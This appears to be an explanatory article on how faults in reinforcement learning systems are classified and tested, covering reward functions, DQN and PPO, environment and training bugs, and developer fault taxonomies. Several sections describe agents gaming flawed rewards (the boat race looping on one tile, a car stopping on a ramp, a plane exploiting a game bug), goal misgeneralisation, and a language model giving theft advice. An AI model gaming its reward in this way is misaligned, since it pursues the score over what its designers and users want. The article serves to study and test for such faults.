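# Faults in reinforcement learning systems: how they are classified and how testing finds each kind

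## What is in a reinforcement learning system, and what can be faulty?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The designers write a reward function, which scores what happens after each action, rather than rules for what the program should do in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to collect more reward. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robots, driving and recommendation systems, and more recently to language models, with an automatic grader scoring their work.

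Faults in these systems are hard to notice. Conventional software with a serious bug often stops or prints an error message, but Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* that a reinforcement learning program with a serious bug will often train to the end without an error, and the only sign of trouble is odd behaviour.

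### The learning loop

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, usually a simulator. At each step the agent receives the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, and the return is the total reward collected in it.

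*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses a car on a highway as its example. The car sees the road through a front camera and can turn left, turn right, go straight or do nothing. It gains a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. The episode ends after ten seconds or at a collision. The reward includes no penalty for collisions. A car that crashes misses only the points it would have earned in the time left, so a crash in the last second barely lowers its total.

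Researchers describe the loop as a Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T is the transition function. T(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and not on anything earlier.
- R is the reward function, which gives the reward for an action in a state.
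- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. It sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) adds a sixth item, the set of states from which an episode may start. Testers care about this set because they can override it.

The discount factor enters through the quantity that training tries to make large, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

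G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third. Developers usually plot the undiscounted return while the algorithm optimizes the discounted sum, and the two may not rise and fall together. The policy may also receive only part of the state. The highway car's camera faces forward, so the car doesn't observe a truck approaching from behind, even though the truck is part of the state.

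### How DQN and PPO learn

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy relies on a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. Two algorithms appear very often in work on faults.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained what they called a deep Q-network, or DQN, to play seven Atari games from the screen image. The network estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action: the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy is then simply to take the action with the highest Q-value. To improve the estimates, training compares Q(s, a) with a target built from what happened next,

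y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and shifts the weights to shrink the gap. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone.

Three other parts keep this process working. A replay buffer stores past steps, one million frames in the Atari experiments. Training draws small random batches from it because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from in order. The exploration rate is the probability that the agent ignores its Q-values and acts at random; Mnih and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Later versions of DQN also have a target network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes this as a second copy of the network that supplies the Q-values in the target. The program refreshes the copy only once every set number of steps, so that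 the target stays fixed in between.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO's network outputs action probabilities directly. The program runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and computes an advantage A for each action taken, which measures how much better things went than a learned value function had predicted for that state. It then passes over this batch several times, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, before collecting a new batch.

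Several passes over one batch can push the policy too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A).

With clipping, once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, making it even more likely brings no further gain, and neither does making a bad action more than 20 per cent less likely. A program without clipping would still run, but Schulman and colleagues found that it scored much lower. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Programmers can also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random and so serves the same purpose as the exploration rate in DQN.

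### Faults, failures and tests

A fault is a defect in the system that can cause a failure, which is bad behaviour during a run. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place a third term, the error, between the two. An error is a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the system's external behaviour. A fault is dormant until it produces an error. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification is inadequate. An agent that maximises a badly chosen reward fails in this way.

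The usual definition of a fault is hard to apply to learned programs. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) starts from the glossary of the engineering body IEEE, which defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a computer program. A policy network consists of numbers, and a tester cannot point to one of them as the incorrect step. Riccio and colleagues instead use another entry in the glossary, the data-sensitive fault, which causes a failure only in response to some particular pattern of data. Zolfagharian and colleagues define a fault as "a problem in the RL policy" that may lead the agent to fail. They also describe functional faults, where an episode reaches a state that breaks a stated requirement, and reward faults, where an episode's return is at or below a set threshold. In these two terms, "fault" means what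 was called a failure in the older vocabulary.

Testing a learned policy means running it from a chosen test configuration and judging the run. The test configuration is the starting state together with the environment's settings, such as a parking layout, the initial position of a robot's joints or the shape of a road. *DreamTest* (2026) and *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) both call it an environment configuration. Betten and colleagues define a test more strictly as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is a starting state and key fixes every random draw the simulator will make. They also have the policy always take its most likely action, so the same test always gives the same run. Without the key, a policy could pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

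A test oracle decides whether a run passes or fails. Betten and colleagues write it as a function that takes the record of the run and returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge, which Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe as a bottleneck for automated testing generally. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, illustrate an easy case with an agent that must land a spaceship without crashing or running out of fuel. It is much harder to write a rule that decides whether the descent was reckless. Metamorphic testing can avoid this difficulty by comparing two runs. For example, if the tester doubles the gravity, the agent should use more thrust. If it doesn't, it is faulty, though passing this test doesn't rule out other faults.

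A test can also fail because the test itself is faulty. For example, if no sequence of actions could have landed the ship from its starting height with the fuel it had, the crash is not evidence of a fault in the policy. Betten and colleagues therefore keep only tests that at least one of a set of trained policies has passed.

### Five places where a fault can lie

The spaceship agent illustrates a system from design to use. Its inputs are its position, angle, angular velocity and whether its legs touch the ground. It can fire the main engine, fire either side thruster, or do nothing.

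Design starts with the reward function. A reward-specification fault occurs when this function ranks behaviour differently from how its designers want. Gross and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to descend fast and hit the surface hard because the designers weighted fast landing too heavily. In this case, the training itself has worked correctly.

The environment can also be faulty. Bouchoucha and colleagues list simulators that return infinite or undefined numbers and simulators that lack a proper end state. If a simulator never marks a crash as the end of the episode, the DQN target for the action that caused it still includes the estimated value of whatever follows, so the agent learns to expect reward after the crash.

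Many developers never think about the link between the environment and the trainer, the code that collects experience and updates the policy. The environment may run in a different process, on a different machine or in a different programming language from the trainer. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, define a boundary fault as a difference between what one side sent and what the other received. Their list of real cases includes two that raised no error. Version 1.22 of PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, turned some continuous actions into whole numbers, so a spaceship's throttle would have lost every setting between off and full. Version 0.4.2 of the training library Tianshou dropped the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving.

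The fourth place where faults can occur is the training code and its settings. A programmer can forget to include exploration, fail to update the target network or set the learning rate too high. The section after next covers the faults that developers report.

The last component is the learned policy, which can be faulty even when all the others are sound. A policy that lands a spaceship well in ideal conditions may make it lurch sideways over sloping ground or under different gravity. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that repairing the source code does not prevent such failures, because the policy remains imperfect and the environment partly random. The policy picks the actions, so it is involved in every crash. Locating a fault therefore means asking what someone would have to change: the reward, the simulator, the link, the code, or the policy itself through further training.

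The faulty part of a reinforcement learning system is seldom obvious from the outside. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A developer had written a DQN agent for CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, and its return rose for a while and then stuck at a low level. The cause was missing exploration. The agent always took the action its network rated highest, so it never found out what the other actions would bring. The accepted fix was to have the agent act at random with probability 2^(−episode/30), which means always at the start, half the time by episode 30 and about one time in a thousand by episode 300.

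Many other defects would have produced the same curve. A low limit on the number of steps cuts episodes short and can cap the return. A target network that the program never updates can stall learning. A reward function that rewards staying upright gives a flat line once the spaceship has learned to hover. Correctly written code can also produce the symptom. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN tends to overestimate its Q-values because the maximum in the target favours estimates that are too high, and scores in some Atari games dropped when the overestimation began. The policy may also have reached the best return the task allows, in which case there is no fault.

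The obvious second chart to check is the loss, which measures the gap between the network's estimates and their targets. A falling loss means progress in most machine learning, but Bouchoucha and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning the loss need not follow performance at all, because the agent generates its own training data and the data change as it improves. Repeating the run with another random seed helps somewhat, although developers surveyed by Nikanjam and colleagues complained that results vary greatly from seed to seed.

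A healthy learning curve is also weak evidence that a system is free of faults. Gou and Lu inserted faults into the link in four simulated control tasks and checked whether the return still rose by a set amount. When a fault altered at most a tenth of the values it could reach, this check caught no more than one run in ten. Changing a single value typically moved the final return no more than changing the seed did. In the most extreme case, they replaced every reward with zero. On Pendulum, where zero is the best possible return, the training log then showed a perfect score while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. Milder faults mostly left the policy intact and corrupted only the record of the experiment. However, all four tasks gave frequent rewards and all the runs used PPO, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not carry over to tasks where reward is rare.

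### What the tester can see

How well a tester can separate these causes depends on access, which Riccio and colleagues divide into three levels. A black-box test uses only the system's inputs and outputs. A data-box test, a category they introduced, adds the training data, which for a reinforcement learning agent are the episodes it went through while learning. A white-box test can also use the code, the settings, the network's weights and the activity inside the network during a run.

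A tester with black-box access can establish that the spaceship crashes on slopes, but can learn little about why. The training episodes would show whether it ever encountered a slope. Somebody has to inspect the program's internals to discover that the target network never received its new weights. Even with that access, code coverage, which is widely used in ordinary testing and measures how much of a program's code the tests have executed, is of little use. Riccio and colleagues note that almost any test executes all of the code around a learned model, since that code is mostly a plain series of library calls.

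Data-box access suits the common case where a supplier hands over an agent and its training log but keeps the model private. *DreamTest* uses such a log to train a model that predicts whether a given configuration will end in failure. It is not always clear which methods count as data-box, though. Zolfagharian and colleagues call their method data-box, yet it groups similar states by the agent's Q-values, which a log of only states, actions and rewards would not contain.

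## How do functional faults, reward faults and wrong reward functions differ?

Zolfagharian and colleagues define both functional faults and reward faults as properties of an episode. If a car crashes in one episode and crawls along in another, the first episode has a functional fault and the second has a reward fault. Neither episode shows whether the reward function itself is wrong, because that depends on how it ranks whole policies.

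### Two ways for an episode to go wrong

The definitions start from the faulty state, a state in which one of the system's requirements does not hold, whatever reward the agent has collected by then. It is often the last state of the episode. On the highway the requirement is that the car hits nothing, so a faulty state is a collision. An episode has a functional fault if it contains a faulty state. It has a reward fault if

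r′(e) ≤ τ,

where r′(e) is the return of episode e and τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. Zolfagharian and colleagues set τ at 100 for the highway car and give driving at 25 miles per hour all the time as an example of a reward fault.

Suppose the ten-second drive has 150 time steps. This number and the episodes in the table are invented. The car still gains a point for each step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below.

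| Episode | Return | Functional fault | Reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout, no crash | 150 | No | No |
| 25 mph throughout, no crash | −150 | No | Yes |
| Fast, crash at step 120 | 120 | Yes | No |
| Fast, crash at step 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |

The crash at step 120 is a difficult case for testers because the return looks normal. Zolfagharian and colleagues observe that functional and reward faults are often in tension. For example, a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and may earn more reward. Their search tool, STARLA, looks only for functional faults. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) add in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that low reward often accompanies failure, but that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere. In CartPole, every successful test gives the same return, so the return can't show which tests came close to failure.

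Both definitions sort failures, and the defect behind the crash at step 40 could lie in any part of the system.

### A reward that prefers the wrong driver

Now take two policies for the same car, again with invented numbers. The careful one slows down in dense traffic. It spends 20 steps below 60 miles per hour and never crashes, so it earns 130 − 20 = 110. The reckless one never slows down. In 90 per cent of episodes it gets away with this and earns 150, and in the rest it crashes at step 75 and earns 75. Its average return is

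0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 75 = 142.5.

The reward function gives the reckless driver 32.5 more points. Its designers presumably don't prefer reckless driving, so the function has a reward-specification fault, even if no training run ever produces the reckless policy.

Counting reward faults would not have revealed this. With τ at 100, the careful policy has no reward faults, and the reckless policy has them only in the one in ten episodes where it crashes. The careful policy has the lower count, but that depends on the threshold. If the tester raises τ to 120, every careful episode becomes a reward fault, while nine in ten reckless episodes still pass.

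Under this reward function, the reckless policy's average return is 150 − 75p, where p is its probability of crashing. This average drops below 110 only when p is above 53 per cent.

Real reward functions have had the same problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven gave the higher return to the crash. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still have an expected return at least as high as a parked car's. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply. The calculations show which behavior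 each function rewards more, but a car trained on one of them may have learned to drive some other way.

This last point explains why better training can make an agent's behavior worse. A weak training run on the highway might stop at the careful policy, while a stronger one finds the policy that scores 32.5 points more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observed this in simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions, trained agents on them with networks of different sizes, and scored the agents separately on a "true" reward.

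In one task, the agent controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, while the flawed one favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway no longer had to brake. Those cars far outnumbered the stopped one, so the average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the people in the stopped car were stuck. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the agent became capable enough.

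### A second score that the agent never sees

Pan and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had a second score to compare with the first. Using two scores goes back at least to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced eight test environments on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each environment has a reward function R and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers actually want. The paper calls a task a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and something makes it hard for the agent to achieve the right goal.

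The boat race is a specification problem. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing a lap, but it makes no progress around the track, which is what R* counts. The lava world is a robustness problem. The agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge moved by one cell.

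Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and A2C, a policy-gradient method, on these tasks. In the boat race, both collected high reward but scored poorly on R*. In the lava world, both earned low reward, with average test returns of −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A tester could detect the lava world failure from the reward curve, but would need R* to detect the boat race failure.

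Leike and colleagues also argue that specification problems deserve priority because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. A more robust agent collects more reward, so training pushes agents towards robustness, but nothing in a faulty reward function pushes the agent to correct it. However, training encourages robustness only to the conditions that the agent meets there, and the lava agents never trained with the bridge in its new place.

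Leike and colleagues wrote a hidden performance function by hand for each toy grid, but they accept that in real applications it exists only implicitly, in what the designer wishes for. A tester usually has a short list of requirements, such as "no collisions", which covers part of R*. Functional faults can then help the tester find a wrong reward function. For example, the highway car that crashed at step 120 earned 120 points, ten more than the careful car earns for a safe drive. Comparing these two episodes is enough to show that the reward function is wrong.

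### When are two reward functions in conflict?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average discounted return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

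J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two reward functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either function doesn't count. Usually one function is the true reward and the other is the proxy, the reward function that the designers wrote. In the highway example, the two functions rank the careful and reckless drivers in opposite orders.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how easily two rewards can conflict. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen, the robot's and owner's rewards are still unhackable because they never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, though one sometimes ties sets that the other ranks differently. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the two are hackable, because the robot's reward ranks a clean attic above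 a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding can also make rewards hackable. Counting every room as 1 is harmless if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the rounded reward wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (really worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues then prove that almost no proxy is unhackable when the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random. If neither reward is constant, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically.

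The argument is simplest for policies that can remember a coin toss:

1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both.
2. Build a mixed policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises, the mixture improves under both rewards.
3. Any other policy π is exactly as good as some mixture with λ = α under the first reward, and as good as some mixture with λ = β under the second.
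4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other. The rewards would then be hackable, so α must equal β.
5. As this holds for every π, both rewards put all policies in the same order.

The same result holds for policies without memory, though the proof is harder, and it still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some proxy differs from the true reward without reversing its ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line.

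Hackability alone should not count as a reward-specification fault, because practically every reward function is hackable and the term would then be of little use to a tester. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. Training is unlikely to find such policies. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. In practice, the important question is whether training is likely to reach policies that the two rewards rank differently.

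*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

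The looser definition fits the highway example well. If the careful driver is the base policy and the true reward is the speed points minus a penalty for each crash, the two rewards agree at every step, because the careful driver never crashes. A tester who checked the reward function against records of careful driving would find nothing wrong. The rewards differ only once training has found the reckless policy. Pan and colleagues likewise found that agents exploited flawed rewards, most of which had a strong positive correlation with the true reward.

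### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

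In goal misgeneralisation, a policy earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. In one example, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" both earned full reward in training, so nothing in training distinguished them. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

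Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralised goal earns a low return, while an agent that exploits a wrong reward function earns a high return on that function. An episode in which the CoinRun agent misses the coin earns zero, so it is a reward fault at any threshold of zero or more. It is a functional fault only if someone wrote down that the agent must collect the coin.

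An agent can also earn a low return because it is incompetent in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal, using an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it avoided every obstacle, followed the partner and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its reward falling. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is also capable of the intended task in the new conditions.

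The kind of fault affects which repair will help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment. A better model should make a clumsy agent more capable, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal worse, because the agent would pursue that goal more competently.

### Reward and policy together

The table crosses the two questions: whether the reward function is right, and whether the policy is good at collecting it.

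| | Policy collects the reward well | Policy collects the reward badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward function is right** | Intended behaviour, such as the CoinRun agent in training | Weak training or failure in new conditions, such as the lava world agents, or the CoinRun agent once the coin moves |
| **Reward function is wrong** | Reward hacking, such as the reckless car or the boat that steps back and forth | A hidden reward-specification fault, such as the careful car or the car at 25 mph |

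Goal misgeneralisation moves a policy along the top row. The policy looks fine while testing resembles training, but moves into the right-hand column when conditions change. The bottom right-hand cell is the one most likely to mislead a developer. The car at 25 miles per hour has an obvious problem, its return of −150, and the obvious remedy is to train it better, but with this reward function better training leads towards the reckless policy.

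Functional faults can occur in any of the four cells. Even a well-trained car with a sound reward function will sometimes crash if another driver makes a collision unavoidable. Reward faults occur mostly in the right-hand column, provided the threshold is sensible. A tester therefore can't tell which row the system is in from either kind of episode fault alone.

### Cases that fit badly

Some reward functions rank behaviour correctly but are still bad to learn from. *muPRL* (2024), which collects faults from real projects, includes rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode and rewards that the program rescales when it shouldn't. An agent rewarded only at the end of an episode may never receive a reward to learn from. Such a system belongs in the top right-hand cell because the ranking is right and the policy is poor, even though the reward is what needs to change.

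A wrong number in the code is also hard to classify. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes a bug planted in a treasure-hunting game that cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the agent gets more reward by staying near the small treasures. The paper classes this as a tuning error, separate from reward hacking. Its planted reward-hacking faults include traffic lights that switch rapidly, which raises throughput per second while the queues grow. The treasure bug is a reward-specification fault in its effect, because it changes how the reward ranks behaviours, but it could have come from a typing error, like any other fault in a program.

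A failure can also come from both the reward and the simulator. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, so they collected a high reward for doing nothing. Either fixing the bug or adding a reward for moving forward would prevent this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, puts exploited rewards and broken environment constraints under separate headings but calls its categories "somewhat overlapping".

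*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a mathematical reason for the overlap. A simulator that gets the environment's behaviour wrong can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that for every such reversal, some wrong reward function would reverse the same two policies in a correct simulator. The reversed ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether the simulator or the reward function is wrong.

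Faults are hardest to classify when nobody knows exactly what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the reward function didn't distinguish the two in training because the target was always a yellow line.

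Shah and colleagues leave a similar question open about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model gave detailed advice. Training may have included few harmful questions, so that the model learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed among themselves.

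## Which faults do developers report?

Developers whose agents fail to learn often ask for help on Stack Overflow or in GitHub issues. Two research teams have turned these reports into taxonomies of reinforcement learning faults, which sort faults into types and types into groups. Both teams modelled their work on *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019), which did the same for deep learning in general. The two teams disagree on whether a badly designed reward function counts as a fault in a program.

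### From forum posts to fault types

Nikanjam and colleagues looked for reported faults by searching Stack Overflow for questions tagged "reinforcement-learning" or with the name of one of four frameworks (OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce). They found 2,072 questions and kept the 329 with an accepted answer, since acceptance is some evidence that the diagnosis was right. They added 432 closed issues from the frameworks' GitHub pages, for a total of 761 questions and issues.

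They then read each artefact and dropped it if it didn't concern fixing a bug, if the bug was in the framework itself, if it was an ordinary programming mistake, or if they couldn't work out the cause. They gave each remaining artefact a short descriptive label, a procedure known as open coding, and grouped similar labels into types and the types into larger groups.

Only 27 real faults were left, about one for every 28 artefacts. They fall into 11 types, so each type has two or three cases on average. That is enough to show that each type occurs in practice, but too few to estimate how common it is.

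### Mistakes in writing the algorithm

The 11 types form four groups:

- **Interacting with the environment.** The program never moves the environment on to its next step, misses the end of an episode, or fails to reset or close the environment afterwards. For example, a developer may put the reset call in the wrong place, so that the next episode doesn't begin from a proper starting state.
- **Exploration.** The agent doesn't explore at all, like the CartPole agent described earlier, or explores at a bad rate. If the developer of that agent had typed 3 instead of 30 in the formula for random actions, the agent would have almost stopped exploring by episode 30, before it had tried very much.
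- **Network updates.** This is the largest group. The program uses a wrong update rule, updates at the wrong frequency, updates the wrong network or calculates the gradients wrongly. A DQN program that refreshes its target network too often, for instance, makes the targets shift along with the estimates, and learning becomes unstable.
- **Output layer.** The network's last layer has the wrong form or the wrong activation function, the calculation applied to its outputs. A sigmoid function squeezes every output to between 0 and 1, so a Q-network for the highway car that ended in one could never predict a negative return.

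Nikanjam and colleagues then sent a survey to 210 people active in reinforcement learning projects or who had answered questions about it. Nineteen replied, eight of them researchers and eleven developers. For each type of fault, they said whether they had encountered it, whether it was minor or major, and whether it was easy or hard to detect and fix.

Missing exploration was rated worst, with 12 of the 19 respondents (63 per cent) calling it both major and hard. The question about difficulty covered detection as well as repair. The fix in the CartPole case was only a couple of lines of code, but the fault can be hard to detect because many other faults produce the same flat learning curve. Nobody rated a missing reset as hard. With so few respondents, small differences between the fault types mean little.

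Nikanjam and colleagues also asked survey respondents what the taxonomy had missed. The most frequent suggestion, from three respondents, concerned how developers define the problem, including the reward function and the evaluation metrics. One mentioned the difficulty of "defining reward systems for new environments". The researchers set these comments aside as not directly related to faults in programs.

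Leaving reward functions out of the taxonomy fits the team's question, which was where a program departs from the algorithm it is supposed to implement. A DQN program with a terrible reward function can still implement DQN correctly. However, developers have to write reward functions themselves and often get them wrong. DRLinter, the code checker the team built from the taxonomy, doesn't cover these faults either.

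Three of the same researchers soon contributed to a different kind of study, which gave reward its own category. *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023) sorted 927 Stack Overflow posts by what the developer was struggling with. One person building an agent for the game Flappy Bird could process the screen image but did not know how to turn it into a reward. A study of faults would leave this post out because it asks for help with a part not yet written.

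### Mistakes in using a library

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) focused instead on developers who apply a tested library implementation of PPO or DQN to their own problem. They therefore searched GitHub for projects that use Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of ready-made algorithms, and found 4,272 repositories, of which 43 were active, reasonably popular and about reinforcement learning. These 43 supplied 1,120 issues, code changes and proposed changes. They also collected 1,667 posts from Stack Overflow and two sister sites on data science and artificial intelligence. The total of 2,787 items is 3.6 times as many as in the earlier study.

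Two people labelled each post independently. Thomas and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.546 before the raters discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards. By the usual rule, values below 0.667 are too low to use and values above 0.8 are reliable.

The lower number is a better measure of how clear the fault types are. Two experts reading the same post often saw different faults in it, even though they could pick from a shared list of labels, which makes agreement easier. The higher number measures the agreement they reached by discussing their differences, and a new pair of raters might settle them another way.

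The result was 48 fault types in eight top-level groups. One group covers the reward function, and the table shows the other seven.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Too little training, an unsuitable network, or badly scaled inputs | Every episode starts from the same state, so the agent overfits to it |
| Inference | The trained policy chooses actions in a different way from in training | A policy trained to act partly at random must now always take its top action |
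| Environment setup | Poorly defined states, actions or end-of-episode flags | The state leaves out information that the agent needs |
| Replay buffer | Wrong size, contents or sampling | The buffer is so large that training keeps drawing outdated steps |
| Network update | Updates are wrong or badly timed | The target network is not independent of the main network |
| Exploration | Too much, too little or the wrong kind | Random actions die out before the agent has found the good states |
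| Regularisation | The entropy bonus has the wrong weight | The bonus is too small to keep the policy exploring |

Many of the 48 labels begin with the word "suboptimal". For example, a replay buffer size that is wrong for one task may suit another. Thomas and colleagues count such settings as faults because they stop agents from learning. This standard is looser than the usual definition of a fault, which is an incorrect step in a program.

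### Eight faults in the reward

Thomas and colleagues list eight types of reward fault. The first is a suboptimal reward function, typically one with badly chosen weights. For example, a reward for a four-legged robot may need to encourage speed while penalising vibration and energy use, and the developer has to set each weight by hand.

The second is the sparse reward, which arrives only rarely, like the CoinRun agent's points for reaching the coin.

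A reward function may also fail to cover the agent's full range of behaviour, because the developer considered what the agent should do but overlooked other things it could do. The highway reward, which does not account for collisions, is close to being an example of this fault.

The fourth type occurs in reward shaping, where developers add small rewards along the way to make learning easier. One common method gives each state a potential Φ, which is higher for more promising states, and pays the agent for the change at each step:

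F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When these payments are added up over an episode of T steps, with discounting, everything in the middle cancels and the total is

γᵀ · Φ(end state) − Φ(starting state).

If the potential of every end state is zero, only the second term is left. It is the same for all policies that start from the same state, so shaping can't change which policy is best. If an end state has a nonzero potential, the agent gets a bonus that depends on where and when the episode stops.

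Suppose the potential for the spaceship rises from 0 at its starting height to 100 at the ground, and γ is 0.99. A crash at step 50 earns a shaping bonus of about 61 points, while a soft landing at step 200 earns about 13. The developer wanted to guide the ship towards the ground, but the bonus gives it about 47 more points for crashing early than for landing softly later. Setting the potential to zero once the episode ends removes the difference.

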